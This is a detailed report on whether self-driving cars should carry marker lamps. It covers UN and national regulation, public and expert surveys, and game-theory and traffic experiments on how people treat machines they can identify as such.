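The Working Party on Lighting and Light-Signalling discussed the first draft of the regulation at its October 2026 session. Japan wanted to finish it without delay. The European Commission and the Netherlands expressed reservations about the turquoise colour and suggested consulting the UN's road-safety forum. The chair asked the task force to continue its work and prepare an official document for the next session, so the lamps still have no UN regulation. According to UNECE's *TF AVSR*, the task force had listed a possible conflict with the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic among its open questions in April.

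Japan had hoped the lamp rules would be ready at the same time as the UN's general regulation on automated driving systems. The UN's vehicle forum adopted that regulation in June, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems*. Carmakers do not yet have international rules for showing other people that the system is driving.

### National rules

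Among the large car markets, Japan has the clearest duty to mark self-driving vehicles. Since April 2023 its Road Traffic Act has required operators of driverless services to show on the vehicle that it is driving itself. For automated cars with a driver on board, the transport ministry asks manufacturers to put an "Automated Drive" sticker on the back. The sticker stays on when the human takes over, so it shows that the car can drive itself but not whether it is doing so.

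Since August 2022, the Chinese city of Shenzhen has required self-driving cars to show an outside indicator light while driving in automated mode. China was also drafting a national standard that included blue-green lamps. In October 2023, Germany and OICA showed the UN working party a test car that followed the basic concepts of both the SAE guideline and the Chinese draft (UNECE, *AVSR task force demonstration of ADS marker lamps*, 2023).

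In the United States, Mercedes-Benz had to ask individual states for permission to fit marker lamps, because the federal lighting standard made no provision for them and states restrict the colours that a vehicle may show. In December 2023 the company announced that California had given it a two-year permit for turquoise lamps on test cars, and that Nevada had allowed them on production cars from the 2026 model year. The lamps were meant to show that Drive Pilot, the company's system for slow motorway traffic, was in control. The permits did not require other companies to fit them. Nevada had used a cruder mark in 2012, when it gave Google's test car a red number plate with an infinity sign.

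Mercedes-Benz also studied its lamps on public roads in the United States and Germany. *ADS Marker Lamps* reports that switching them on did not impede traffic or put other road users at unnecessary risk. This is mildly reassuring, but the company had an interest in the result. The tests also used "Level 3" cars, which need a person in the driving seat who can take over on request, and people may behave differently towards an empty car.

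German vehicle rules permit only lamps that they prescribe or expressly allow, so a turquoise lamp needs an exemption. The motoring club ADAC wants marker lamps on automated cars and argues that they should be visible from all sides and uniform in colour and shape, partly to limit manufacturers who might use their own designs for marketing (ADAC, 2025).

British officials have been more sceptical. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 created an authorization scheme for self-driving vehicles but did not itself require an outward sign. At the October 2023 session, the British expert saw no benefit in the lamps and warned that the public "could react unexpectedly". He suggested radio links between vehicles, and between vehicles and the road, instead. Such links could inform another car's computer or a traffic-control centre, but not a pedestrian at a crossing.

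### Surveys of the public and of experts

*Driverless Futures?* (Tennant, Stares and colleagues, 2022) reports a late 2021 survey of 4,860 people in the UK, conducted through online panels. 86% agreed that it "must be clear to other road users" when a vehicle is driving itself. In a parallel survey of 1,890 Americans, 78% agreed.

Tennant and colleagues also asked 80 people whom they loosely call experts, and only 46% agreed with the statement. They used a convenience sample, inviting 48 people directly and finding the other 32 through Reddit forums. Almost nine in ten were men, and 37 worked on developing self-driving technology. The UK report says that 61% of the experts rejected the statement, which cannot be right if 46% accepted it. The dedicated report on the experts gives 46% throughout, so that figure is safer. On either figure, the experts' views are far from the public's.

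The 86% also calls for some caution, because the statement mentioned no lamp, no cost and no risk of bullying. Respondents supported other demands for openness just as readily, and 91% wanted companies to be able to explain what their vehicles had done. Many people clearly want to know whether a vehicle is driving itself, but the survey did not measure how much delay or danger they would accept in return.

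Many of the same respondents expected human drivers, and to a lesser extent pedestrians, to take advantage of cautious self-driving vehicles. Yet 77% wanted the vehicles to drive more cautiously than humans do. A car that met these preferences would be easy to recognize and easy to exploit. Tennant and colleagues note a related tension, that people want self-driving cars both to blend into traffic and to stand out from it.

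Clear majorities of the experts also expected other road users to cause problems for cautious vehicles, and the experts were less often undecided than the public. That may partly explain their reluctance to label the cars. But the public expected similar problems, though with less certainty, and this did not turn them against labels.

### The case for marking

A company that tests a self-driving car on a public road also tests it on the people outside the car, usually without asking them. Marking the car with a lamp does not mean they have given informed consent, since a cyclist who objects to the car still has to travel. But the lamp lets her keep her distance and, if the car does something alarming, report a fault in an automated system instead of blaming a driver. Two thirds of the British respondents thought that self-driving vehicles should come to the roads only with the support of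 a clear majority of the public. It is hard for people to judge these vehicles from experience if they do not know which ones they have met.

ADAC is more concerned with everyday misunderstandings. Where a road narrows, drivers settle who goes first by looking at each other and waving. If the person in the driving seat of an automated car waves a pedestrian across, the wave has no effect on the car, and the pedestrian may step out just as it moves off. If she saw the lamp and understood it, she would know not to rely on the gesture. ADAC points out that, as ordinary models get automated modes, nobody will be able to tell from the type of car whether a person is driving.

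### The case against marking

A turquoise lamp can correct people's expectations only if they know what it means, and at first few will. Even those who do will learn only that some system is driving, because two companies' cars could show the same light and still respond quite differently to a child at the kerb. In its April 2026 position paper, which GlobalAutoRegs summarizes, OICA objects that nobody has demonstrated a net safety benefit in real traffic.

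OICA also fears that people could use the lamps to single out cars to attack, and that thieves could use them to pick out lorries to rob. The paper mentions the safeguarding of children, presumably because a lamp might reveal that a child is travelling without an adult in charge. OICA also worries about spoofing, in which an ordinary driver mounts a turquoise lamp on his own car. The ban on manual switches in approved cars would not prevent this.

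The lamp adds less to these risks if the vehicle is already recognizable as self-driving. A taxi with sensors on its roof and nobody at the wheel can attract bullies without a lamp. The lamp would make the biggest difference to a car that looks like any other and has somebody in the front seat, as in Volvo's plan. But ADAC's argument is also strongest for this car, because its occupant might wave.

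OICA's paper opposes making the lamps compulsory, but the association does not oppose the lamps themselves. It helped to demonstrate one in 2023 and wants to widen the regulation to include trailers. Its members would have to pay for compulsory lamps, which is a reason to read its list of dangers with some care.

Marking could also shift blame onto other drivers. ADAC wants them to see the lamp and "adapt their behaviour accordingly". After a crash, a manufacturer could argue that the other driver had fair warning and should have left more room. Legislators who require a marker lamp could, however, specify that it does not change who is liable. Learner drivers in Britain, for example, display a red L, which encourages others to be patient with them, but they are still responsible for their own mistakes.

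## Exploitation in cooperation experiments

The carmakers' case against marker lamps and Volvo's plan for unmarked cars both rest on the prediction that people will take advantage of a machine once they recognize it. Researchers have tested this prediction in social dilemma games, in which each player earns more by acting selfishly, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if neither does. In most of these experiments, people cooperate less with a partner when they believe it is a machine. Researchers call this shortfall the "machine penalty".

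People may hold back from cooperating with an AI because they distrust it, or because they expect it to cooperate and exploit that. An operator who has to disclose the AI can win over people who distrust it by showing that it is reliable, but the same evidence will only encourage people who exploit it.

### The Trust game

Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm exploitation*, designed nine online experiments to tell these explanations apart. The 1,975 participants, all in the United States, each played one game once, for a bonus of up to two dollars, and knew whether they were playing against an anonymous human or an AI. The AI was far simpler than current AI systems. It could not talk or learn, and it chose at random, cooperating as often as human players in the same position had. Any difference in how participants treated it therefore came from their being told it was an AI.

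In the Trust game, the first player can end the game, which leaves both players with 30 points, or cooperate and leave the decision to her partner. The partner then either shares, so that both get 70 points, or takes 100 and leaves her with nothing. A point was worth two cents, so the partner earned 60 cents more by betraying her than by sharing.

Participants who moved first cooperated with an AI about as often as with a human (78% and 74%). Among those who moved second, 75% cooperated after a human had cooperated, but only 34% did so after an AI had. Distrust cannot explain this gap, because second movers knew that their partner had already cooperated when they chose. The AI's cooperation was not a surprise either, since 83% of second movers had expected an AI to cooperate before the game, compared with 79% who had expected a human to.

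### What the label costs a cooperative agent

An agent that moves first earns 30 points if it ends the game at once. If it cooperates, it earns 70 points when its partner shares and nothing otherwise. When partners take it for a human, 75% of them share, so it earns an average of 0.75 × 70 = 52.5 points, which is 22.5 more than it would get by ending the game. When they know it is an AI, 34% share, so it earns an average of 0.34 × 70 = 23.8 points, which is 6.2 fewer. Cooperating earns more on average only if at least 43% of partners share (30 ÷ 70).

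At first, labelling an agent as an AI benefits the people who exploit it. Second movers earn an average of 77.5 points with a cooperative partner they believe is human and 89.8 with one they know is an AI. But the agent loses more than they gain, so the two players' joint earnings fall from 130 points to 113.6. If the operator then reprograms the agent to end the game at once, each player gets only 30 points. People who exploit labelled agents may therefore eventually find that none of them cooperate.

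This is the strongest numerical case for concealment in the research on games, but its weakness is that nobody lost anything when a participant betrayed the AI, because its points did not go to anyone. A participant who reasoned that a program has no use for 70 points was not being unscrupulous. Exploiting a real self-driving car is different because its passengers would lose time.

Karpus and colleagues partly addressed this in replications. They told some participants that the AI's earnings would go to the institution it represented, and gave others only a brief description of the AI. In the Trust game, both groups still exploited the AI. But an institution is a vague victim, and the researchers wanted further tests in which the AI's payoff clearly mattered to somebody.

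### Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and Stag Hunt

In three other games, both players chose at the same time without knowing the other's move. The table shows their results alongside those of the Trust game.

| Game | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with an AI | Expected a human to cooperate | Expected an AI to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, moving first | 74% | 78% | 56% | 55% |
| Trust, moving second | 75% | 34% | 79% | 83% |
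| Prisoner's Dilemma | 49% | 36% | 59% | 52% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% | 67% | 70% |
| Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% | 78% | 79% |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, which has the same structure as the earlier game with £10 stakes, 49% of participants cooperated with a human and 36% with an AI. Some of that difference could reflect fear, since slightly fewer participants expected the AI to cooperate. But participants who did expect cooperation also cooperated less with an AI (54%) than with a human (71%).

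The game of Chicken resembles merging traffic. If one player pushes ahead and the other yields, the first gets 100 points and the second gets 20, but if both push ahead, they get nothing. Participants yielded to a human 69% of the time and to an AI 56% of the time, although they thought both were about equally likely to yield. They had no reason to think that this AI always yielded. Drivers may believe that self-driving cars always do, which could add to the effect on a real road.

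These two games provide weaker evidence than the Trust game. The differences of 13 percentage points are statistically significant in one-sided tests, which can detect only a drop in cooperation. In two-sided tests, both would narrowly miss the usual threshold for significance. The Trust result is large enough to be significant in either test.

The Stag Hunt game tests another possibility, that people simply want to beat machines. If both players cooperate, each gets 100 points. A player who defects against a cooperative partner gets only 50, but the partner gets nothing. If participants had mainly wanted to outdo the AI, many would have given up 50 points to finish ahead of it. But 80% cooperated with the AI and 86% with a human, and the difference was not significant. Karpus and colleagues conclude that people defect against machines for personal gain, not to beat them.

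The results also rule out the idea that people treat AIs just like human outsiders. Earlier research found that people cooperate less with members of other groups mainly because they expect less cooperation in return, but the participants did not expect less cooperation from the AI than from humans.

### Guilt

A player who cooperates first in the Trust game might only want the 70 points, so her partner may not feel he owes her anything. Karpus and colleagues therefore invented a game, Reciprocity, in which one player's move can only be motivated by kindness. The participant starts by passing the turn to a partner. The partner can gain nothing by passing it back and risks losing everything. If she passes it back, the participant chooses between two dollars for himself and one dollar each.

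Of the participants who reached this last choice, 43% shared with a human and 22% with an AI. Those who took everything reported much less guilt when their partner was an AI. Bahador Bahrami, a neuroscientist and one of the researchers, said in LMU Munich's press release about the experiments, *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI* (2021), that people "are fine with letting the machine down".

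Guilt may explain the gap, but the experiment does not establish this. Participants rated their feelings after choosing, and people who expected to feel guilty may have shared, which would remove them from the comparison. Karpus and colleagues suggest another explanation. People may cooperate with each other because they see that both are giving something up. If they believe a machine only does what its programmers built it to do, they may not see its cooperation as a sacrifice that calls for one in return.

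LMU Munich also applies the finding to traffic, claiming that drivers would yield to each other but refuse to yield to self-driving cars. This goes well beyond the results, because the experiments didn't involve driving and about a third of participants repaid the AI when they could have cheated it.

### The transparency–efficiency tradeoff

People usually deal with the same customer-service bot or a neighbour's self-driving car more than once. In a repeated game, the agent can reward good treatment and punish bad treatment, and people have time to learn that it is a decent partner. The AI label might therefore matter less over time.

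*Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in which 698 people played at least 50 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with either a human or a bot. The bot played well but could not talk. It ran S++, a learning algorithm that rewards cooperation, forgives occasional lapses and punishes persistent defection.

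The researchers also lied to about half of the players about whether their partner was a human or a bot. Of the 350 people who played with a human, they told 170 the truth and 180 that their partner was a bot. Of the 348 who played with the bot, they told 188 the truth and 160 that their partner was human. This let them separate the effect of being a bot from the effect of being called one. Coelingh had suggested a similar comparison for Volvo's cars.

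People cooperated in 46% of rounds with bots and 41% with humans, mainly because cooperation between humans declined as the game went on, while bots kept it steady. But telling people their partner was a bot reduced cooperation by about ten percentage points, or five moves in a 50-round game, which cancelled the bots' advantage. A bot that passed as human got more cooperation than a real human did. A bot that disclosed what it was got less, and drew level by the end only because cooperation between humans had declined.

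Labelling the partner a bot made no significant difference to cooperation in the first round, but significantly reduced it in the second and third, whether the partner had previously cooperated or defected. So people did not start out hostile to bots, but they were less willing to reward them for cooperating or forgive them for defecting. The difference persisted even after fifty rounds of good conduct by the bot.

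Part of the ten points may come from how the algorithm responded to people's treatment of it. S++ adjusts to the payoff it has learned to expect. That expectation fell further when players knew they were facing a bot, and S++ then became less likely to try for mutual cooperation. A strict measure of the label effect would hold the agent's behaviour fixed, but here the algorithm stayed the same while its moves could change. An operator would care about the combined loss, since any agent that learns from its users could respond in the same way.

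Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues also tried to increase cooperation without deception. They told another 190 players that their partner was a bot, and that data suggested people were "better off if they treat the bot as if it were a human". These players cooperated no more than those who had not seen the message. This is surprising, because the message appealed to their self-interest and was probably true, since players who cooperated more with bots tended to earn more. But one sentence before a game is a weak intervention, and players may not have believed it.

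In this game, S++ punished players who kept defecting, so both sides lost. The machine penalty was therefore not profitable exploitation of the sort found in the Trust game. The experiment is the best evidence against Brynjolfsson's guess that a recognizable bot would be no less efficient, but it tested one algorithm in one game, years before ChatGPT.

### Japan and the United States

Until recently, most of the evidence came from Western countries. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compared 600 people in Japan with the Americans from the 2021 study. The participants in Japan played the Trust game or the Prisoner's Dilemma for similar stakes, with the same instructions translated into Japanese.

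In the Trust game, 66% of Japanese second movers repaid a human's cooperation and 56% repaid an AI's, a difference that was not significant. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, 41% cooperated with a human and 42% with an AI. By the earlier calculation, a first mover that cooperates in Japan would earn 0.56 × 70 = 39.2 points on average even if everyone knew it was an AI. Ending the game earns 30 points, so the argument that a labelled agent does worse by cooperating does not hold for the Japanese figures.

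Karpus and colleagues overstate their result when they write in their abstract that exploitation of cooperative AIs "is absent in Japan". Across both games, 69% cooperated with humans and 61% with AIs when exploitation was possible. If a gap of that size really exists in Japan, the experiment had only a 23% chance of detecting it. The comparison between countries is firmer for the Trust game, where the gap was significantly smaller in Japan than in the United States, even after the researchers adjusted for age, gender, religiosity and experience with economics. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the evidence for a difference was inconclusive.

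The Japanese experiments took place in the summer of 2021, during the pandemic, and the original American ones came earlier. The difference in timing could matter, because Americans cooperated more in Chicken during the pandemic than before it. It is unlikely to explain the Trust result, though, since Americans still exploited the AI in Trust during the pandemic.

Japanese participants also felt guiltier than Americans about exploiting an AI. On a scale from 0 to 6, they rated their guilt at 2.5 on average, compared with 0.7 for Americans. Americans who had exploited a human rated theirs at 1.5. The researchers mention earlier findings that people in Japan are more likely to believe that robots can have emotions, but they call this explanation speculative. Japanese participants may also have thought more about the people who might be behind the AI.

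### ChatGPT as a stand-in for a person

Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, removed the main weakness of the earlier studies by giving the AI's earnings to a real person. An early version of ChatGPT, from January 2023, made decisions on behalf of a human participant, so anyone who cheated the AI was cheating that participant. This setup is also closer to how agents such as Duplex work.

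The main experiment had 2,905 participants and five games. In the treatments with disclosure, people on the other side made two decisions in every game, one in case their partner decided personally and one in case ChatGPT did. They treated ChatGPT worse in all five:

- In the Prisoner's Dilemma, 56% cooperated with a human and 49% with ChatGPT.
- In Stag Hunt, the figures were 76% and 70%.
- In a version of the Trust game, 74% trusted a human with their money and 62% trusted ChatGPT.
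- In the Ultimatum Game, where one player proposes how to divide ten units of money and the other can reject the offer, they offered a human 4.81 units and ChatGPT 4.53.
- In a game where both players earn more if they name the same planet, 69% made the most popular choice with a human and 60% with ChatGPT.

Exploitation cannot explain all of this. Nobody gains by naming a different planet from their partner, and in Stag Hunt a player who defects against a cooperator would earn more by cooperating. People seem to have found ChatGPT harder to predict than humans, and they rated AI as less trustworthy and less cooperative. They were wrong about this in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt, where ChatGPT always cooperated.

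The Stag Hunt result also casts doubt on the earlier finding that people expect as much cooperation from machines as from humans. In 2021, Karpus and colleagues found a gap of six percentage points (86% for humans, 80% for machines), but with 205 participants they could not distinguish it from chance. Dvorak and colleagues found a gap of the same size with over 1,900 participants, and it was highly significant. Lower expectations therefore probably contribute to the machine penalty, at least when the machine is ChatGPT.

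Participants still exploited ChatGPT somewhat. In the Trust game, a player can hand over two units of money, which the experimenter triples, and the partner decides how many of the six to return. Participants returned an average of 2.55 units to humans and 2.35 to ChatGPT, a much milder difference than the drop from 75% to 34% in 2021. Handing over the money was profitable in both cases, with an average profit of 0.55 units for humans and 0.35 for ChatGPT. The effect may have been smaller because a real person bore the loss, but the studies also differed in country, stakes and design. Asking people to decide for a human and an AI side by side may also have affected the results, either by drawing attention to the difference or by making unequal treatment look unfair.

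In other treatments, Dvorak and colleagues did not disclose who had made the decision. Participants knew that their partner might have delegated it to ChatGPT, and most expected that people would often do so. Yet they behaved as they did towards humans, although the researchers had expected a drop. In this setting, an operator could avoid the penalty by not disclosing the agent, without claiming that it is human. Users seem to have sensed this, since they delegated 41% of their decisions when nobody would know and 38% when the other player would.

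In the researchers' simulations of the payoffs, involving ChatGPT still raised average earnings in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt when everyone knew about it, because its reliable cooperation outweighed the effect of disclosure. Most of the benefit went to the people who played against it, not to the users it represented.

### Partners that can talk

Participants in these experiments could not talk to the machine. Two studies from 2026 let them, and the machine penalty shrank or disappeared.

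In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 people in two British laboratories played repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas. In three of the four groups, participants knew that their partner was a chatbot running on GPT-5.2. They cooperated in 49% of rounds when they couldn't chat with it, 84% when they could chat once before each game, and 85% when they could chat before every round. In the fourth group, people chatted with other people before every round. They cooperated about eight percentage points less than those who chatted with the AI. This difference was borderline statistically significant and had faded by the last three games.

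This is the opposite of a machine penalty, but the label may still have had an effect. GPT-5.2 almost always opened by cooperating and rarely defected first, which made it a better partner than most humans. People may have cooperated with it because of this behavior, despite knowing it was an AI. The comparison has other flaws. People had 120 seconds per chat with the AI but only 40 with each other, and the human pairs played at a different university. No humans played each other in silence, so it is unclear whether the 49% was itself a penalty.

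The payoffs also gave people less reason to exploit the AI. Each player got 30 points a round if both cooperated and 17 if both defected. A player who defected against a cooperator got 37. After each round the game had an 80% chance of continuing, so it lasted five rounds on average. Over five rounds, two players who always cooperated would each get 5 × 30 = 150 points. A player who always defected would get only 37 + 4 × 17 = 105 if their partner cooperated at first and then answered defection with defection. GPT-5.2 did punish defection this way, and for longer than humans did. In the one-off Trust game, the AI could do nothing about a betrayal.

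Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, removed this protection by giving each participant a new partner in every round. They recruited 1,152 students in China to play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, exchanging messages with their partner before each round. Some played with humans, others with agents running on GPT-4. The researchers gave each agent one of three characters. Cooperative agents aimed for the best outcome for both players and almost always cooperated. Selfish agents pursued their own interests. Fair agents favoured equality but gave slight priority to their own interests, so they usually cooperated but occasionally broke a promise to do so.

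Students who knew they were dealing with machines cooperated with the fair agents about as often as other students cooperated with humans. They cooperated significantly less with both the selfish and the cooperative agents. They rated the cooperative agents as more trustworthy and likable than humans, but many still took advantage of them. These results fit the 2021 explanation better than they fit distrust, and they suggest that the weak penalty in Japan does not extend to East Asia in general.

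Students who had agreed to cooperate broke their word more often with a fair agent than with a human. Overall cooperation rates were about the same partly because fair agents secured more agreements than humans did.

Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment without disclosing who was a machine, telling students only that their partners were "intelligent machines or humans". The main results did not change, and the cooperative agents still did worse than humans. Some students may have guessed which partners were machines, but they could exploit the agents without knowing this, because after several rounds they could see that these partners always cooperated. Dvorak and colleagues gave no feedback between games, so their participants could not learn how their partners behaved. Concealing that an agent is an AI may therefore protect it in a single encounter, but not if people can learn from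 its behaviour that it will always cooperate.

### One AI in a group

Many agents will deal with several people at once. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) put 236 participants into groups of three humans and one bot. In each of ten rounds, every member received 100 tokens and decided how many to put into a common pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.5 and divided equally among the four. They told some groups that the fourth member was an AI and others that it was human. The bots followed the same simple rules in both conditions.

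The researchers had predicted that people would contribute less alongside an AI, but average contributions in the two conditions differed by only 0.4 tokens. An equivalence test ruled out a difference of more than five tokens in either direction. The researchers chose that limit after registering their plans, but the test is still more informative than a non-significant result alone. Participants who afterwards played a Prisoner's Dilemma with a member of their group did not cooperate significantly less if the group had included an AI.

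The rules of the game explain much of this. Each token paid in returns 0.375 tokens to every member, so anyone who holds one back to spite the AI deprives it of 0.375 tokens and the two other humans of 0.75 between them. Participants also saw only the group's total and could not tell what the AI had contributed. Whether the AI gave everything or nothing made no significant difference to how people played, so it isn't surprising that calling it an AI made little difference either.

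Mutzner and colleagues contrast their result with 2025 work by Makovi and colleagues, who did find a machine penalty in groups whose members believed all their partners were machines. The label may matter less where humans share the consequences and nobody can single out the AI. By contrast, a driver who cuts in front of a car marked as self-driving can see which vehicle will have to brake.

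## How drivers and pedestrians treat marked self-driving cars

Unlike a player who cheats an AI in a game, a driver who cuts in front of a self-driving car risks a crash, so he needs to be fairly sure that it will brake. A sign on the car might convince him, if he believes that self-driving cars always give way. He might also notice that the car drives timidly, whether or not he knows that a computer is driving it. Leaving the car unmarked, as Volvo planned, would not stop him from noticing this.

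### Separating the label from the driving

Suppose that drivers leave an average of 10 metres when they cut in front of an ordinary car, but only 8 metres in front of a marked robotaxi. They might leave less room because they recognize the robotaxi or because it drives differently. To separate these effects, a researcher also needs to measure the gap in front of a car that drives like the robotaxi but looks ordinary. If that gap averages 8.5 metres, the driving style accounts for 1.5 metres of the difference and the markings for 0.5, so removing the markings would widen the gap by only that much.

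The effect of a label can also depend on how the car drives. A "self-driving" sign helps other drivers predict what the car will do, based on what they have heard about such cars or seen them do. The sign could therefore make people more likely to push in front of a timid car and less likely to push in front of an assertive one.

Most experiments fake the automation so that they can keep the driving the same while changing how the car looks. In a "Wizard of Oz" test, a human secretly drives a car that looks automated. In a simulator, researchers can program all the cars to behave identically and change only their appearance. Recordings of real robotaxis are more realistic but lack this control.

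### The Maryland motorway study

In 2019, Jenness, Benedick and colleagues ran an experiment in Maryland for the US road-safety agency, NHTSA, that is the closest thing to the comparison Coelingh suggested in 2016. *Conventional Vehicle Driver and Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Interactions* (2026) describes how they drove the same 2018 Cadillac around a loop of motorways 48 times. The car looked ordinary on 16 trips. On the other 32, it had "self-driving" and "automated vehicle" written on its sides and back, and a pod of equipment on its roof. An illuminated sign on the pod read "Automation ON" on half of these trips and "Automation OFF" on the rest.

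The car had Super Cruise, an assistance system that steers and controls the speed on some motorways, but it could not drive itself without a driver watching the road. On half of the trips with each appearance, the driver switched Super Cruise on, obeyed the speed limit and hid both hands below the wheel. On the rest, the same driver steered by hand, kept up with the traffic at up to 5 mph over the limit and varied the speed a little. This let the researchers compare the effects of the signs and the driving.

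A second researcher sat in the back and noted how passing drivers reacted, while sensors measured the distance to the vehicles in front and behind. A vehicle counted as tailgating if it stayed less than one second behind the Cadillac for at least 20 seconds, and as cutting in if it entered the lane less than 0.6 seconds ahead. The table combines results for the two driving styles. The first three rows show shares of passing drivers, the fourth a share of the vehicles that followed the car, and the last a share of those that moved into its lane ahead.

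| What other drivers did | No signs | "Automation OFF" | "Automation ON" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked at the car for over two seconds | 2.9% | 28.4% | 30.8% |
| Looked surprised | 0.1% | 3.9% | 6.7% |
| Moved to a lane farther away | 2.5% | 4.2% | 5.3% |
| Tailgated | 11.1% | 14.1% | 10.2% |
| Cut in | 11.8% | 12.7% | 14.3% |

When the car carried either sign, 29.6% of passing drivers took a long look, about ten times the share without signs. Twenty drivers waved or gestured, and people in 28 vehicles seemed to be taking photographs or videos. Nobody did either when the car had no signs. Drivers also took longer to pass the marked car, about 5.5 to 6 seconds on average compared with about 4.5, and were nearly twice as likely to move a lane farther away (4.8% with signs, 2.5% without). The long looks are a small safety problem, because a driver who stares at the next lane is not watching the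 road ahead.

The study found no clear evidence that drivers bullied the car more when it was marked. Tailgating was about as common with signs (12.2%) as without (11.1%), and the share of cut-ins did not differ significantly either. Cut-ins increase across the table in the order Coelingh would have expected, but differences of this size could easily arise by chance. The study cannot rule out a modest effect. By a standard calculation from its counts, a marked car could truly face anywhere from about 2 percentage points fewer cut-ins than an unmarked one to about 5 more, and 5 more would be a sizeable increase on 11.8%. About 27 vehicles per trip moved into the lane ahead of the car, with or without signs.

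Tailgating was significantly less common with "Automation ON" (10.2% by the study's detailed counts; a misprint in one table would make it 9.8%) than with "Automation OFF". Jenness and colleagues take this as a hint that drivers responded to the sign's meaning as well as its novelty. The hint is weak because drivers tailgated the "ON" car about as often as the ordinary one. The unusual figure is therefore the one for "OFF", and there is no obvious reason for drivers to crowd a self-driving car because a human has taken over. A test of all six combinations of appearance and driving style found no significant difference in tailgating, which makes it more likely that the result was due to chance.

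The driving style mattered less than the signs. Other drivers moved into and out of the neighbouring lane more often when the Cadillac was using Super Cruise, perhaps because it was going more slowly, but they did not tailgate it or cut in significantly more often.

The study's main weakness is that the marked car was a novelty. Nobody was testing self-driving cars around Washington in 2019, so hardly any of these drivers had met one before or had a chance to learn what they could get away with. The researchers did not test an equally strange sign unrelated to automation. They also tested only on motorways, in daylight and good weather, outside the rush hour. The Cadillac mostly stayed in the right-hand lane, where there was seldom any need to negotiate with other drivers, and there was always a person at the wheel.

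The observer in the back seat knew which sign was showing, and this could have affected the counts of glances and surprised faces. Jenness and colleagues had planned to have people who did not know which sign was showing code these reactions from video, but the picture quality was too poor. The results on tailgating and cut-ins came from sensors, so the observer's knowledge does not affect them.

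### The Delft field test

A Dutch experiment found that drivers left less room in front of a car they took to be automated (Soni, Reddy and colleagues, 2022, *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles*). Eighteen men drove their own cars along a quiet road near Rozenburg, where they repeatedly met the same Toyota Prius. On some runs it had a fake laser sensor on its roof and a "Self-driving" sticker on its side. The same professional driver drove it at the same speeds every time, but held the bottom of the steering wheel when pretending that the car drove itself.

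At the start of each run, the participant waited beside the road as the Prius approached at 40 km/h, and lowered his hand at the last moment he would still have pulled out in front of it. Participants waited significantly longer to lower their hands when the car looked automated, so they would have accepted a smaller gap. They also left less space when they pulled back in front of it after overtaking.

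Half of the participants then read that the self-driving car avoided risks, detected everything around it and accurately predicted what others would do. Their average gap in front of it fell from 8.8 to 7.6 seconds. The others read that the car could not always detect its surroundings, and their average barely changed, from 6.7 to 6.5 seconds. Some participants said they were not worried because a person sitting in the car could take over.

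All of these gaps were long. At 40 km/h a car covers about 11 metres a second, so even after reading the praise, the first group would have left around 84 metres on average. They had shortened a generous gap, and what remained was still too long for anyone to feel bullied.

Participants did not follow the supposedly automated car more closely or leave less space to the side when passing it. Soni and colleagues suggest that this depends on who has to keep the distance. A driver following another car has to avoid hitting it, but a driver who pulls out in front of one relies on it to slow down, and these participants seem to have expected more of a computer than of a person. They may have been exploiting the car, gaining a little time by making it slow down, or they may have honestly judged that it would react faster.

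People who lack this confidence may do the opposite. Soni and colleagues describe an earlier Chinese test of ten drivers by Zhao and colleagues, in which those who believed in the technology followed an automated car closely, while sceptics kept farther back. A label could therefore change many people's driving without changing the average much.

The Dutch sample was small and unusual. All 18 participants were men, and 12 of them worked in science, technology or engineering. Before the test, the researchers showed them pictures of how to tell the two versions of the car apart, which may have suggested that they should treat them differently. The participants also responded by lowering a hand instead of pulling out, so they were in no danger of being hit if they misjudged a gap.

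### Simulator studies

In simulators, marking cars as self-driving has had little effect by itself. In TRL's *Driver responses to encountering automated vehicles in an urban environment* (2017), 60 people drove through a virtual Greenwich after reading that self-driving cars avoid risks and obey traffic laws. The other cars all behaved identically, but some had a roof sensor to mark them as automated. Most participants found the marked cars easy to pick out.

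In one task, participants had to cross a stream of 20 cars, with gaps that grew from half a second to 6.5 seconds. They didn't exploit the automated cars by waiting for one and pulling out in front of it. When 20% of the traffic was automated, 18% of those who pulled out did so in front of an automated car, and when 80% was automated, 82% did. These shares are about what they would have been if participants had ignored the sensors that marked the automated cars. The gaps they accepted were also no smaller in front of automated cars than ordinary ones.

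Drivers did accept slightly smaller gaps when most of the traffic was automated, averaging 4.42 seconds compared with 4.62. Perhaps people relax when they believe most cars around them are careful. If so, marking a single car would change little, but marking thousands might make drivers bolder towards everyone, including other human drivers.

The second task asked participants to overtake a slow vehicle while another car came up in the overtaking lane. They pulled out in front of the approaching car in 9 of 120 drives when it was an ordinary car, 15 of 120 when it was an automated car with a discreet sensor, and 21 of 120 when the sensor was conspicuous. Volvo had feared this pattern, but TRL considered the numbers too small for a reliable test. Some participants pulled out in at least four of their six drives, so the totals depend heavily on a few people. TRL also noted that its volunteers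 described themselves as unusually patient and careful, so the study may have underrepresented the drivers most likely to bully automated cars.

Li, Lee and Yang (2023), in *Do Drivers have Preconceived Ideas about an Automated Vehicle's Driving Behaviour?*, tested the effect of the label where a road narrows and one car has to let the other through. A message told participants either that the approaching car was automated or that an experimenter was driving it from another simulator, but the researchers had programmed both to move identically. The label did not affect participants' ratings of the encounter. They felt safer and trusted the car more when it moved aside as it yielded. However, similar ratings don't rule out different treatment, because a driver can feel equally safe with two cars and still push in front of only one of them.

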